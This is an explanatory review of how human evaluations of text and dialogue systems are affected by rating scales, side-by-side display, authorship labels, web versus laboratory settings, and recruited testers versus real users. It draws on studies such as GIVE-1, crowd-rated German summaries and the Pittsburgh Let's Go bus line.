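Clearer instructions can reduce noise in ratings. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked the errors in each translation and scored the translation from 0 to 100. The researchers compared an existing procedure with one that added a tutorial, clearer guidelines and a scale in steps of five with written descriptions. The average difference between two translators' scores for the same text fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. When the researchers recalculated the ranking of the four sets of translations from parts of the data, it was about equally stable under both procedures. With so few sets, and some much better than others, even noisy scores could put them in order.

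### Rating scales and other texts on the screen

Khashabi and colleagues compared yes-or-no ratings with a five-point scale, and averages with majority votes. Neither choice made much difference, though averaging five-point ratings was slightly more stable. Rating many answers once each reduced the variance more than rating a third as many answers three times each, which fits Riley and colleagues' finding for translation. The test included only one system, so it doesn't show whether the scale affects how systems rank.

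The text shown next to the one being rated can affect ratings more than the scale does. Karpinska and colleagues ran another version of their task in which workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story from the same prompt and rated both. GPT-2's relevance score was 2.70, down from 3.44 when workers saw its stories alone. The human stories scored 3.49, close to their day 3 score and 0.79 above GPT-2's. They also led clearly on coherence and likability.

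The researchers think people who see only incoherent stories rate them more generously, while seeing a good story on the same screen reminds them what the scale is for. If so, separate ratings systematically inflate the weaker system's scores. However, the workers were again new and earned 35 cents for two stories instead of 20 cents for one, so these differences may also have affected the ratings.

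Zouhar and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment. Professional translators scored ten Japanese translations of each English document, nine by machine translation systems and one by a person. The screen showed one, two, three or four translations at a time, and the researchers randomized the order of these conditions. The table compares the average scores of five of the ten when shown alone and when shown with two others.

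| Translation | One at a time | Three at a time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.4 | 83.2 | 2.8 |
| CommandA-MT | 76.5 | 78.1 | 1.6 |
| Claude-4 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 2.8 |
| Human translator | 75.5 | 81.3 | 5.8 |
| Laniqo | 58.0 | 64.5 | 6.5 |

Showing three translations instead of one raised the average score across all ten systems from 72.9 to 76.9. The gains were uneven, and the human translator moved from fifth place to third, overtaking CommandA-MT and Claude-4. The top two and bottom two systems stayed the same. The changes in the middle may be partly due to chance, since some of those scores were less than a point apart.

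Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once. This cut the time to score a passage from 78 seconds to 54, and the average difference between two translators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. They found that a translation's position on the screen had very little effect. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a better one was next to it. They chose the neighbours at random, so this affected all systems in much the same way. Always showing one system next to the strongest competitor would have put it at a small but constant disadvantage.

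### Labels and descriptions

Labelling text as AI-written usually lowers its ratings. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments on creative writing, run between March 2023 and June 2024 with about 27,000 participants. According to *Lit bots beware*, the University of Michigan's summary of the research, disclosing AI involvement lowered evaluations by an average of 6.2%. The researchers also presented the AI as more human or as a collaborator, but nothing they tried reliably removed the effect.

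Authorship labels can change which text people prefer. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed 556 people pairs of passages, one from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and one from GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or a dream. Each person randomly got no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. With correct labels they chose it 47.8% of the time, which is too close to half to show a preference either way. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, also found a strong preference for text labelled as human, even when the labels were wrong.

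Whether a label changes which text people prefer depends on how far apart the texts' ratings are. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated advice by a language model at 4.05 on average and advice by humans at 3.46. Labelling advice as AI-written lowered its rating from 3.91 to 3.60. That drop of 0.31 is about half the difference between the two sources, so if the two effects add up, the model's advice would still be rated higher with correct labels.

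Not every experiment has found that an AI label lowers ratings. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) randomly assigned 254 people to read a short story that was labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or given no label. The labels had no reliable effect on average ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, although people thought the stories labelled as human-written had taken far longer to write. With roughly 85 people per group, the experiment could have missed a 6% drop in ratings.

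If two chatbots carry the same "AI" label, much of its effect should cancel when researchers compare them, but the effects of descriptions that differ between systems won't. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people to one of six language models and to a page that described it accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read the unflattering one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed.

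The quality of what people produced depended on which model they used, and the description had no detectable effect on it. A company that tells testers which chatbot is the new premium version may therefore collect ratings that favour that chatbot even if it is no more useful.

### Device, pay and the chance to ask questions

None of these experiments isolated the effect of the evaluator's device, the pay, whether the source text was visible or whether evaluators could ask questions. Zouhar and colleagues kept each translation's column the same width however many translations they showed, so column width did not affect their comparison, but they did not test screen size. Small screens could plausibly affect ratings, but researchers cannot use these results to calculate a correction.

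In the experiments by Karpinska and colleagues and by Clark and colleagues, pay rose only when the task became longer, so the effect of pay alone is unknown. Comparing published studies would not help much either, because 35 of the 45 papers that Karpinska and colleagues surveyed did not report what the workers earned.

Karpinska and colleagues came closest to testing the value of asking questions when they had two of the teachers discuss the ratings they disagreed on most. The teachers reached agreement in about 80% of cases. Some disagreements arose because one teacher marked slang as bad grammar and the other accepted it as suitable for the story. A supervisor could have settled that with one answer at the start. In about 20% of cases, however, a teacher said their own earlier rating was a lapse, and no answer from a supervisor would have prevented those lapses.

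### Variation that belongs to real use

Some of these conditions are part of real use, so removing them also removes effects that researchers need to know about. The phone company's customers, for example, will usually know that a machine wrote the answers. Ratings of unlabelled answers can show which chatbot writes better answers but may not predict which one customers will prefer.

Abdulmumin and colleagues' students most often disagreed over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and Setswana political commentary often criticises people indirectly. The researchers also treat these disagreements as information about the language and want to keep them, but they want to prevent disagreements caused by fatigue or poor scheduling.

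Researchers can check whether each test condition also occurs in real use. A customer with a billing problem may have a small screen, but won't have just read 60 other answers. The company could therefore include phone and computer users in the same proportions as among its customers, randomly assign the chatbots within each group, and check whether the gap in the chatbots' ratings differs between the groups. It could reduce fatigue with shorter sessions. It may need to test the chatbots both with and without labels, since customers will see the labels but the engineers need to know which chatbot is better without them. Morabito and colleagues recommend either hiding a system's identity or measuring what people expect of it before they rate it.

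## Laboratory sessions compared with evaluation over the internet

Moving an evaluation from a laboratory to the internet usually changes the participants, their devices, the supervision and the instructions all at once. Comparing the two settings can show whether researchers would reach the same conclusion in both, but it is much harder to tell which change caused a difference. One of the few studies in which people evaluated several text generators in both settings dates from 2009, when the systems were far simpler than today's.

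### The GIVE-1 treasure hunt

GIVE-1 was a contest between five computer programs that generated instructions in English. Players searched a virtual 3D world for treasure while one of the programs gave them real-time instructions on where to go and which buttons to push. Each program had access to the state of the world and a plan of the actions needed, and had to put that plan into words a stranger could follow. A player could find the treasure, lose by setting off an alarm, or quit.

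The organisers ran the contest on a website for three months. The site randomly assigned each player to one of the five programs and one of three worlds. The contest produced 1,143 valid games, excluding crashes, developers' tests and players who never finished the tutorial. *Validating the web-based evaluation of NLG systems* (Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues, 2009) then repeated the evaluation in a laboratory with 91 people from a college campus. Each played with all five programs, but the comparison uses only their first game because players had practice by their second. The laboratory used only the easiest world, which accounted for 374 of the valid web games.

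The two groups of players had little in common. The web percentages here cover all three worlds.

| | Web | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 34% | 81% |
| Rated their own English "expert" or better | 62% | 93% |
| Women | 10% | 65% |
| Men | 80% | 31% |
| Free to quit | Yes | Asked not to |

The next table gives success rates and average completion times in the shared world. The success rates leave out players who quit, and the times cover only players who found the treasure.

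| Program | Success, web | Success, laboratory | Seconds, web | Seconds, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 100% | 124 | 144 |
| M | 76% | 95% | 195 | 212 |
| T | 85% | 93% | 174 | 206 |
| U | 93% | 100% | 194 | 195 |
| W | 24% | 17% | 234 | 253 |

Both experiments compared five programs on 17 measures, five from the game's records and twelve from a questionnaire. With ten pairs of programs, 170 significant differences were possible. Of these, 26 appeared only on the web and six only in the laboratory. Wherever both experiments found a significant difference, the two programs ranked in the same order. Koller and colleagues concluded that the web experiment gave comparable and more precise results.

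The web evaluation was more precise mostly because it had more players. On the web, 227 players found the treasure, compared with 73 in the laboratory. If both groups varied equally, the laboratory's standard errors for measures such as completion time were about 1.8 times as large as the web's. A difference that was significant only on the web is therefore not evidence that the programs behaved differently there.

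The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because it covers only pairs of programs for which both experiments found a difference, and some of those differences were easy to detect. Most players using Program W, for example, failed in both settings. *Two approaches to GIVE*, by Boer Rookhuiszen, Obbink and Theune, describes two programs, one designed to be as helpful as possible and the other to entertain. Program W was probably the second.

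The rankings of closer pairs were less stable between settings. T's successful players finished about 20 seconds faster than U's on the web but about 10 seconds slower in the laboratory, and neither difference was significant. When asked whether the instructions came at the right time, players on the web favoured T over U by 73% to 51%, a significant difference. In the laboratory they favoured U by 100% to 64%, but this difference did not count as significant, so it did not break the pattern of agreement. The reversal could be real or an error in the published table, which marks two programs with 100% each as significantly different. To find out whether the setting favoured some programs, the researchers would have had to test whether the differences between programs changed between settings.

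The five programs are now only of historical interest, but this limit on the result still matters because a phone company choosing between two current chatbots is more likely to be comparing a pair like T and U than one like A and W.

### Why the scores themselves differed

Players in the laboratory succeeded more often than those on the internet with four of the five programs and took longer with all five. Koller and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two groups of players, and they looked at language and gender in particular.

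Web players who rated their English at 3 or more out of 5 succeeded significantly more often than those who rated it 1 or 2. With the more proficient group, every program except W had a success rate of at least 86%, close to the laboratory figures. Weak English therefore probably explains much of the lower success rate on the web.

Gender may help explain the longer times. In the laboratory, women took longer than men. Gender also affected six of the twelve questionnaire measures, including the overall rating. The researchers suggest a link with known gender differences in following navigation instructions. Experience with 3D games could be another reason.

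The request not to quit also affected the results. Counting every game, 61% of web players and 80% of laboratory players found the treasure. Leaving out the 15% of web players who quit raises the web figure to 71%, which closes about half the gap. But people probably quit when the instructions were not working for them, so leaving them out makes the programs look better than they were. In the laboratory, some people who would have given up at home may have kept going and found the treasure late, which would raise both the success rate and the average time.

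The study can't separate any of this from the effect of the place itself. Everyone in the laboratory was also on a campus, under supervision and expecting to play five games. GIVE-1 didn't split one group of participants between the two settings, whereas the memory experiment by Uittenhove and colleagues split its students that way.

### The ratings that unhappy players did not give

After each game, players could rate the program's directions overall on a seven-point scale. Laboratory staff asked people to complete the whole questionnaire, and nearly all did. Web players could skip questions, and whether they did depended heavily on how the game had gone.

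| Outcome | Web games | Gave a rating | Average rating | Laboratory games | Gave a rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 227 | 93% | 4.9 | 73 | 100% | 5.4 |
| Lost | 92 | 48% | 3.4 | 18 | 94% | 3.3 |
| Quit | 55 | 16% | 3.3 | 0 | – | – |

The average of the ratings that web players actually gave weights each outcome by the number of people who answered:

*(227 × 0.93 × 4.9 + 92 × 0.48 × 3.4 + 55 × 0.16 × 3.3) / (227 × 0.93 + 92 × 0.48 + 55 × 0.16) ≈ 4.6*

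If the silent players would have rated like others with the same outcome, the average for all 374 players is:

*(227 × 4.9 + 92 × 3.4 + 55 × 3.3) / 374 ≈ 4.3*

The missing ratings thus raise the web average by about 0.3 points. Adjusting for them leaves the laboratory average at 5.0, so the gap between the settings grows from 0.4 to 0.7. If web players had won as often as laboratory players, and nobody had quit, their average would have been 4.6. Roughly 0.3 of the gap therefore comes from worse outcomes on the web, and the other 0.4 from web winners giving lower ratings.

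The adjustment assumes that losers and quitters who gave no rating would have rated like those who did, which cannot be checked with these data. Only about nine of the 55 quitters gave a rating, and the other 46 may have been angrier. If the silent losers and quitters would each have rated one point lower than those who answered, the average would be 4.0. Recruiting more players would not solve this, because the same kinds of people would stay silent.

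Missing ratings can also distort a comparison. Suppose, ignoring those who quit, that players of A and W answered at the rates in the table and gave the same average ratings for each outcome. With web success rates of 91% for A and 24% for W, the averages would be 4.77 and 3.76 if every player's rating were counted, a gap of 1.01. Counting only the ratings received, they would be 4.83 and 3.97, a gap of 0.86. W's average rises more because more of its players lost and gave no rating. Deployed products have the same problem when only some users answer a feedback question.

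Koller and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the questionnaire answers of winners only. That removes the effect of losers who did not answer, but it means that a program whose players mostly lose is rated only by the few who won. In the laboratory, about three of W's players won. They rated it 5.0 on average, slightly above T's 4.9, although 93% of T's players reached the treasure and only 17% of W's did. The equivalent web averages cannot be relied on for comparison because they appear to contain a misprint. They range from 3.8 to 4.7, yet the average for all web winners in the same world is 4.9.

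### Whether the web player is in a more natural situation

Koller and colleagues argue against treating the quitting, the mixed English and the missing answers as defects of the web experiment. A person at home can abandon a frustrating task, as people normally do, while a laboratory subject feels obliged to continue. They also point out that every experiment has a skewed sample, and that testing mostly native speakers at universities could make systems look better than they are.

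They also argue that with hundreds of players, researchers can see a skew in the sample and decide what to do about it, for example by analysing proficient speakers separately or by measuring how much each program depends on its users' English. The web experiment also covered two harder worlds, one to test how programs refer to objects and one to test how they give directions. Some programs performed significantly differently from one world to another. Collecting enough laboratory games to find these differences would have cost too much.

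The argument about quitting is persuasive. If a customer gives up on the phone company's chatbot, the chatbot has failed, and a laboratory study that asks people to stay can't measure that failure. But the web game resembled real use mainly in letting people quit. The organisers supplied the goal, and players lost nothing by leaving. A customer disputing a charge may put up with bad instructions much longer than a player would put up with a dull game. The 15% quit rate shows that evaluation has to include quitting, but we can't use it to predict how many customers would quit.

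### Ratings of the same summaries

*Towards a Reliable and Robust Methodology for Crowd-Based Subjective Quality Assessment* (Iskender, Polzehl and Möller, 2020) compared opinions instead of performance. It used 50 German summaries, each made by copying sentences from Deutsche Telekom's help forum to answer a customer's question. In each setting, 24 people rated every summary from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. The online raters came from the crowdsourcing platform Crowdee, which the laboratory participants also used, on site. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two groups put the 50 summaries in the same order.

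| Quality | Laboratory median | Crowd median | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.31 | 3.71 | 0.925 |
| Grammaticality | 3.44 | 3.69 | 0.873 |
| Non-redundancy | 3.58 | 3.83 | 0.807 |
| Clarity of references | 3.69 | 3.88 | 0.844 |
| Focus | 3.90 | 4.04 | 0.852 |
| Structure and coherence | 3.42 | 3.83 | 0.919 |
| Usefulness of summary | 3.71 | 3.78 | 0.858 |
| Usefulness of forum posts | 3.92 | 3.83 | 0.637 |
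| Informativeness | 3.50 | 3.79 | 0.808 |

The rankings were similar, but the crowd gave higher scores on eight of the nine qualities. Iskender and colleagues found the difference significant for overall quality, non-redundancy, structure and informativeness. Their test treated the two sets of scores as independent, although both came from the same 50 summaries, so it could easily have missed smaller shifts. If the shift is the same for every system, it matters only when scores are compared with a fixed standard, such as a minimum required for launch.

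The high correlations partly reflect the choice of summaries. The researchers picked five from each of ten quality bands, from very poor to excellent, and people in any setting can agree that an excellent summary is better than a terrible one. Two groups of raters would probably agree less about 50 answers that were all fairly good, which is the usual case with current models. The study also did not compare summarisation systems, so it does not directly show whether the setting would change their ranking.

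The weakest correlation was for the usefulness of the forum posts. Iskender and colleagues suspect this is because raters differed in how much they knew about Telekom's products. Another possible reason is that the underlying posts varied less than the summaries, which the researchers had chosen for their varied quality.

Iskender and colleagues' results suggest that a carefully screened crowd ordered these summaries much as a supervised group did. They don't establish the paper's broader conclusion that control over noise, distraction and continuous work makes no difference to such ratings, because the study did not vary any of these conditions separately and other differences between the groups could have hidden their effects. The 46 crowd workers had passed a German test and then a trial in which they had to come close to experts' ratings, whereas the 71 laboratory participants were native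 speakers who took no trial. The laboratory group had written instructions and an instructor who answered questions. The crowd workers were also older, averaging 43 compared with 29.

The crowd evaluation took 20 days, compared with 51 for the laboratory, but its payments were higher. They came to €1,538, including the trial, compared with €1,065 for the laboratory, a figure that leaves out the room and the instructor's time.

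The study also looked at how many crowd ratings each summary needed. The researchers averaged the first one, two, three and so on up to 24 ratings, correlated each set of averages with the full laboratory scores, and fitted a curve:

*correlation = a × (1 − e^(−b × number of ratings)) + c*

For overall quality, *a* is 0.543, *b* is 0.313 and *c* is 0.401. The curve gives a correlation of 0.73 with three ratings per summary, 0.88 with seven and 0.94 with 24. Across the nine qualities, more ratings stopped being worth the cost at between seven and nine per summary. The curve fitted some of the data poorly, so eight ratings per summary is a rough guide.

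It is also a guide only to scoring individual texts. For ranking systems, Riley and colleagues found it better to spread the ratings over more texts.

Two groups of lay raters can agree with each other and still miss things an expert would notice. Iskender and colleagues report that in their earlier work, crowd workers agreed moderately with experts, but only on poor summaries.

Other older comparisons supported evaluation over the web. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) cites a 2011 study suggesting that, with enough crowdsourced users, evaluations of dialogue systems were comparable in quality to laboratory evaluations. *Processing Sentences With Multiple Negations* cites a large comparison in which Mechanical Turk workers' judgements of whether sentences were acceptable were almost indistinguishable from laboratory results.

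### Online raters who use language models

Those results may not hold for today's crowdsourcing sites, because a rater can now ask a language model for the answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two sites, accepting only US participants with approval rates above 98%. Its checks flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk as using a language model. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together rather than answering independently.

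The samples were small, automatic checks can make mistakes, and the survey did not involve rating text. Even so, the gap between the two sites is large enough to matter, and it is consistent with the gap that Uittenhove and colleagues found between the same two sites. Knowing only that ratings were collected online is not enough to predict their quality, and a good result on one site is weak evidence about another.

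Researchers now build some of the laboratory's controls into online studies. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) had Crowdee workers rate summaries and translations. Each worker first rated a practice text that was clearly good or clearly bad, and anyone who rated a good text as bad or a bad text as good had to reconsider. This checked attention and gave workers a mild sense of being watched. The researchers later discarded ratings from people who finished a ten-minute survey in four minutes or less, or who gave a text the same score on every scale. They also repeated two questions for each text to catch inconsistent answers. For *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, researchers asked people at home to use a computer instead of a phone or tablet, to bring conditions closer to a laboratory's.

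These measures catch haste and inconsistency. They are less suited to detecting ratings produced by a language model, which could pass an attention check and rate consistently. In a laboratory, a supervisor can see what is on the participant's screen.

### In-person sessions with newer systems

Direct comparisons using recent models are scarce. *More than Chit-Chat* (2024) comes close. People first talked in person to two versions of a robot that makes small talk. The researchers then picked five of those people at random and showed videos of their conversations to 100 Prolific participants. The online viewers also preferred the improved version, rating it higher on human-likeness, naturalness, responsiveness and casualness, and they raised similar concerns. The preference therefore held in an older and more varied audience. But watching a conversation is a different task from having one,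 and the videos showed only five people. Because one version was clearly better, the study also couldn't show whether the two settings would agree on systems of similar quality.

Some studies recruit participants both in person and online. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025), 672 people tried to match words invented by GPT-4 to their meanings, some on tablets handed to them and others through links posted online. Researchers with a sample like this could compare the two groups with almost no extra work, although people who click a link may differ from those who accept a tablet.

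Supervised sessions can also show why ratings go wrong. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, had 20 people judge texts by GPT-4 and three other models in an office. The researchers followed what each person did on a large second screen and interviewed everyone afterwards. Some participants who had to compare every text with every other admitted that they had started to skim.

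In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues also report that most participants in these sessions struggled to find the instructions and the definitions of the qualities they were rating, such as honesty. Participants had to hold the mouse over a small icon to see the definitions, and clicking on it sent them back to the top of the page. Some found the definitions only after a researcher told them where to look. In an unsupervised study, researchers could not have told from the ratings that these participants had not seen the definitions.

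The researchers then redesigned the page, with an introduction and definitions that opened on a click, and tested it on five new people. Three of them used the definitions without help, but the other two still had trouble finding them.

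## Recruited testers compared with people who need the service

The GIVE-1 players and the Crowdee raters did not need the text they read for anything outside the study, whether they were in a laboratory or at home. Someone who phones for bus times late at night usually needs the answer to catch a bus. Researchers have compared recruited testers with callers who need the service on Let's Go, an automated telephone line in Pittsburgh built at Carnegie Mellon University. Callers say where they are, where they want to go and when, and the system recognises the speech, searches the timetable and reads out an answer. From March 2005 the city's transit authority offered it to people who called at night, when no human operators were working.

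Let's Go is a spoken system, and speech recognition was its weakest part. In *Let's Go Public! Taking a Spoken Dialog System to the Real World*, Raux, Langner and colleagues (2005) measured its word error rate, which is roughly the number of recognition mistakes per 100 words spoken. The rate was 68% in the first three weeks of public calls. With the same recogniser under more controlled conditions, it had been 17% for native speakers and 43% for non-native speakers. Some members of the public called from the street or from rooms with a loud television or a crying baby, and some talked to other people during the call. The researchers had expected trouble, so before opening the line they replaced their experimental version's free-flowing conversation with a cautious design that asked for one item at a time and confirmed each answer. Even so, callers got what they needed in only about 43% of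 calls.

### Students with set tasks and callers with their own

*Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) reviews how 15 earlier studies tested spoken dialogue systems, then reports its own comparison. Each study recruited between 10 and 72 people, mostly students or colleagues, and only one used a market research company to find likely users. Participants usually sat in a quiet room with a good microphone or a landline. In all but one study, they worked through fixed tasks in a fixed order. Most studies paid participants, and two offered a bonus for finishing the tasks.

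Ai and colleagues then ran a conventional laboratory study, in which 39 students, all native speakers of American English, called Let's Go about three journeys. The researchers used maps and pictures to show the journeys, because written instructions might have influenced the students' wording. They compared the 102 usable dialogues from this study with 200 dialogues from four days of public calls to the same version of the system.

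The students completed an estimated 80.7% of their calls and the public 67%. These estimates came from the system's logs and counted a call as complete if the system collected enough information to search the timetable and then reported a result, even if the caller received times for the wrong stop. Completion also depended partly on how long callers were willing to keep trying.

The students' dialogues had more turns, and the students said more words per turn and spoke faster. Public callers interrupted the system more, asked for help more and pressed keys instead of speaking more often. The groups did not differ significantly on several other measures, including how often people supplied information, how often the system asked for it or confirmed it, and how many turns the system rejected as unintelligible. The lack of a significant difference in rejected turns is weak evidence that recognition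 worked equally well for both groups, because a recogniser can accept a sentence and get it wrong. The researchers transcribed the opening turns by hand and found that 20% of the public callers' turns contained only background noise, compared with 2% of the students'.

When Let's Go opened by asking "What can I do for you?", most public callers answered with a bus route, while the students more often named a place. Many public callers already knew their bus and only wanted to know when it would come, but the students had to plan a journey someone else had made up.

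Ai and colleagues had only one system, so they could not test whether testers and the public would rank systems differently, but they saw how it might happen. People who interrupt a lot need short help messages because they will talk over the end of a long one, while students who listen patiently may do better with more detail. A system with long help messages could therefore rank above one with short messages in the laboratory but below it on the public line.

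Behaviour differed even more in another bus timetable service. Turunen, Hakulinen and Kainulainen (2006), in *Evaluation of a spoken dialogue system with usability tests*, compared usability tests with 30 months of real use. Help requests, interruptions, silences and rejected speech all differed significantly, and explicit requests to quit differed most, at 65% versus 3%. Early public use also differed from later use, so a short live trial may not represent an established service.

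### The Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010

Three years after Ai and colleagues' study, several teams built competing systems for the Pittsburgh line. In *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, Black, Burger and colleagues report how the systems performed with testers and then with the public.

The testers were mainly speech researchers from around the world, and most did not know Pittsburgh. A web page gave them eight scenarios, presented mostly as pictures, and each tester phoned each of four systems twice. The organisers used this control test to check that the systems were fit for public service, and they left out SYS2, which had connection problems and completed few tasks. The other three then took turns on the public line in two-day blocks in July and August 2010. Each ran for 14 days, with the same mix of weekdays and weekends.

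The researchers checked by hand whether each call had produced a correct answer, which could be a bus time or a statement that no suitable bus existed. The table gives the percentage of successful calls, with standard errors in brackets. The percentages exclude calls in which the caller never spoke.

| System | Testers | Live callers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYS1 | 64.9% (5.0) | 60.3% (1.9) | −4.6 |
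| SYS3 | 89.4% (3.6) | 64.6% (2.3) | −24.8 |
| SYS4 | 74.6% (4.8) | 71.9% (1.7) | −2.7 |

SYS3 clearly outperformed SYS4 with recruited testers but did worse with the public. Anyone relying on the control test alone would have installed SYS3, and about seven more callers in every hundred would not have received a correct answer.

Black and colleagues did not say which team built which system, but readers can identify two of them from the number of calls. SYS3 matches the entry from the University of Cambridge, and SYS4 matches the one from the phone company AT&T. Thomson, Yu and colleagues describe the Cambridge system in *Bayesian Dialogue System for the Let's Go Spoken Dialogue Challenge*. They wrote while the live test was still running, and concluded from the control test that their system outperformed the other entries.

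The published standard errors show whether chance could explain the reversal. For two independent percentages, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors:

*Testers: 89.4 − 74.6 = 14.8 points, with a standard error of √(3.6² + 4.8²) ≈ 6.0*

*Live callers: 64.6 − 71.9 = −7.3 points, with a standard error of √(2.3² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.9*

Each gap is about 2.5 times its standard error, in opposite directions. The system-by-setting interaction is the difference between the two gaps:

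*14.8 − (−7.3) = 22.1 points, with a standard error of √(6.0² + 2.9²) ≈ 6.7*

That is about 3.3 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance if the two systems really kept the same gap in both settings.

These calculations treat every call as independent, an assumption Thomson and colleagues also state for their own figures. It isn't quite true, because the same testers called repeatedly. In the extreme case where a tester's two calls to a system always ended the same way, the control test's standard errors would be about 1.4 times as large. SYS3's lead with testers would shrink to 1.7 standard errors, but the interaction would still be about 2.5. Some live callers also rang more than once, so the live figures are somewhat less precise too.

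The standard errors also don't allow for the small number of scenarios, and SYS3 may simply have suited those eight journeys.

### How the calls failed

Black and colleagues also recorded what each system told its callers. Combining their percentages shows where SYS3 lost its lead.

| How the call ended | SYS3, testers | SYS4, testers | SYS3, live | SYS4, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 89% | 75% | 65% | 72% |
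| No answer | 1% | 10% | 14% | 11% |
| Wrongly told that no bus was available | 0% | 0% | 18% | 11% |
| Wrong bus times | 9% | 16% | 3% | 6% |

Both systems often wrongly told live callers that they had no bus to offer, but neither ever made this mistake with testers. SYS3 made it more often than SYS4, which accounts for most of SYS4's lead over SYS3 with live callers.

The reversal remains when calls that got no answer are excluded, so it isn't explained by callers who may have hung up because their bus had arrived. Among live calls in which the system gave an answer, SYS4 was right 81% of the time and SYS3 75%. Among testers' calls that got an answer, SYS4 was right 83% of the time and SYS3 91%.

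### Why the ranking changed

Black and colleagues think speech recognition explains much of this. The two systems had almost the same word error rate with testers, but both had more trouble recognizing live callers' speech, especially SYS3.

| System | Word error rate, testers | Word error rate, live callers |
|---|---|---|
| SYS1 | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| SYS3 | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| SYS4 | 27.5% | 35.7% |

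The systems differed in how much they controlled the conversation. SYS4 asked for one item at a time, and when it asked for a bus route it could recognise only bus routes and a few commands such as "go back", as Williams explains in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use*. SYS3 let callers give any information at any point, so its recogniser had to allow for all 1,700 words in its dictionary throughout the call.

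A narrow question makes recognition easier because it encourages a short, predictable answer and leaves fewer words for the recogniser to confuse. Live callers used 1.6 words per turn with SYS4 and 2.2 with SYS3. Black and colleagues suggest that the testers' behaviour may have depended less on how a system prompted them. Perhaps SYS3's open questions did the testers little harm because speech researchers in quiet surroundings could give usable answers, while a tired caller on a noisy street may need more guidance.

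This account is plausible, and earlier work on the same line supports it somewhat. *One Year of Let's Go! Experience* (Raux, Bohus and colleagues, 2006) found that the amount of control a system gave its callers affected both its performance and their behaviour. But nobody tested the explanation directly by giving SYS3's recogniser SYS4's questions. The phone connection may also have contributed, since one of the three live systems, presumably SYS3, ran in Europe and calls to it were sometimes less reliable.

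The scenarios offer another possible explanation, which Black and colleagues don't discuss. According to Thomson and colleagues, every control task specified a departure or arrival time. Most live callers just wanted the next few buses, and SYS4 then skipped its questions about the day and time. Williams found that SYS4 understood times worst, with its best guess correct for only 40% of the times of day people gave, compared with 53% of routes and 56% of places. The control test may therefore have made SYS4 look worse than it was by repeatedly testing something few callers needed. Consistent with this, the share of its calls ending in wrong bus times fell from 16% with testers to 6% with the public, although SYS3's share fell too.

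As in GIVE-1, several things changed at once. The speech researchers, who followed scenarios in quiet surroundings, differed from the public in who they were, what they wanted and where they called from, so the results can't show which difference changed the ranking. Calls from Pittsburgh bus riders following the same eight scenarios would have helped to separate the effect of the callers from the effect of the task.

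### Goals that researchers did not choose

When researchers write the tasks, they also decide how often each kind of request comes up, which can hide how much a technique's effect varies between kinds of request. Earlier laboratory studies had shown that a system handles recognition errors better if it keeps track of several possible interpretations of what a caller said, instead of relying on the recogniser's first choice. Williams found that when SYS4 used this technique on the public line, it raised accuracy by 2.0 points for routes and 8.7 for dates, but lowered it by 3.6 for places and 10.8 for times.

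Some of the harm came from programming errors, which can happen in any setting, and some came from a wrong assumption about what callers would want. The system favoured places with many bus stops when deciding between interpretations, on the assumption that more people would ask for them. It therefore treated the airport, which had a single stop, as an unlikely destination, but many callers wanted to go there. A test with invented journeys can easily miss this kind of error, because the researchers are also guessing the mix of destinations.

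AT&T corrected several of the problems and put a second version on the phone line in the winter of 2011–12. Williams (2012) reports in *Challenges and opportunities for state tracking in statistical spoken dialog systems* that the results were still mixed. He concluded that the method itself had weaknesses, so bad guesses about callers did not fully explain the earlier disappointing results.

Goals also affect what counts as success. A tester who is correctly told that no bus goes to the airport has finished the scenario, but a real caller still has to get there and would much rather learn about a direct bus two blocks away. Black and colleagues raise this problem and ask whether success should be a matter of degree.

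### Patience and need

Testers stayed on the line longer than real users with all three systems in the challenge, for example 155 seconds compared with 111 for SYS1. Testers may be more patient, and Ai and colleagues concluded that their students tried harder than the public. But part of the difference in length may come from the tasks. Someone who wants the next bus on a route they know has less to say than someone who must arrange to arrive at the airport by 10:45.

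Needing the service can also make people more persistent. In the early public calls, Raux and colleagues heard reactions ranging from amusement to sarcasm and "infinite patience". Some callers hung up when a conversation was going badly, then called straight back because they still wanted the bus time. A tester who fails can move on to the next scenario and is usually paid the same.

Repeat calls also complicate the comparison of success rates. If someone's first call fails and their second succeeds, the success rate per call is 50%, although the person got the answer. Live completion rates per call can therefore understate how many people a service eventually helps. Counting people instead would hide the time lost on failed calls, so researchers would need to report both rates.

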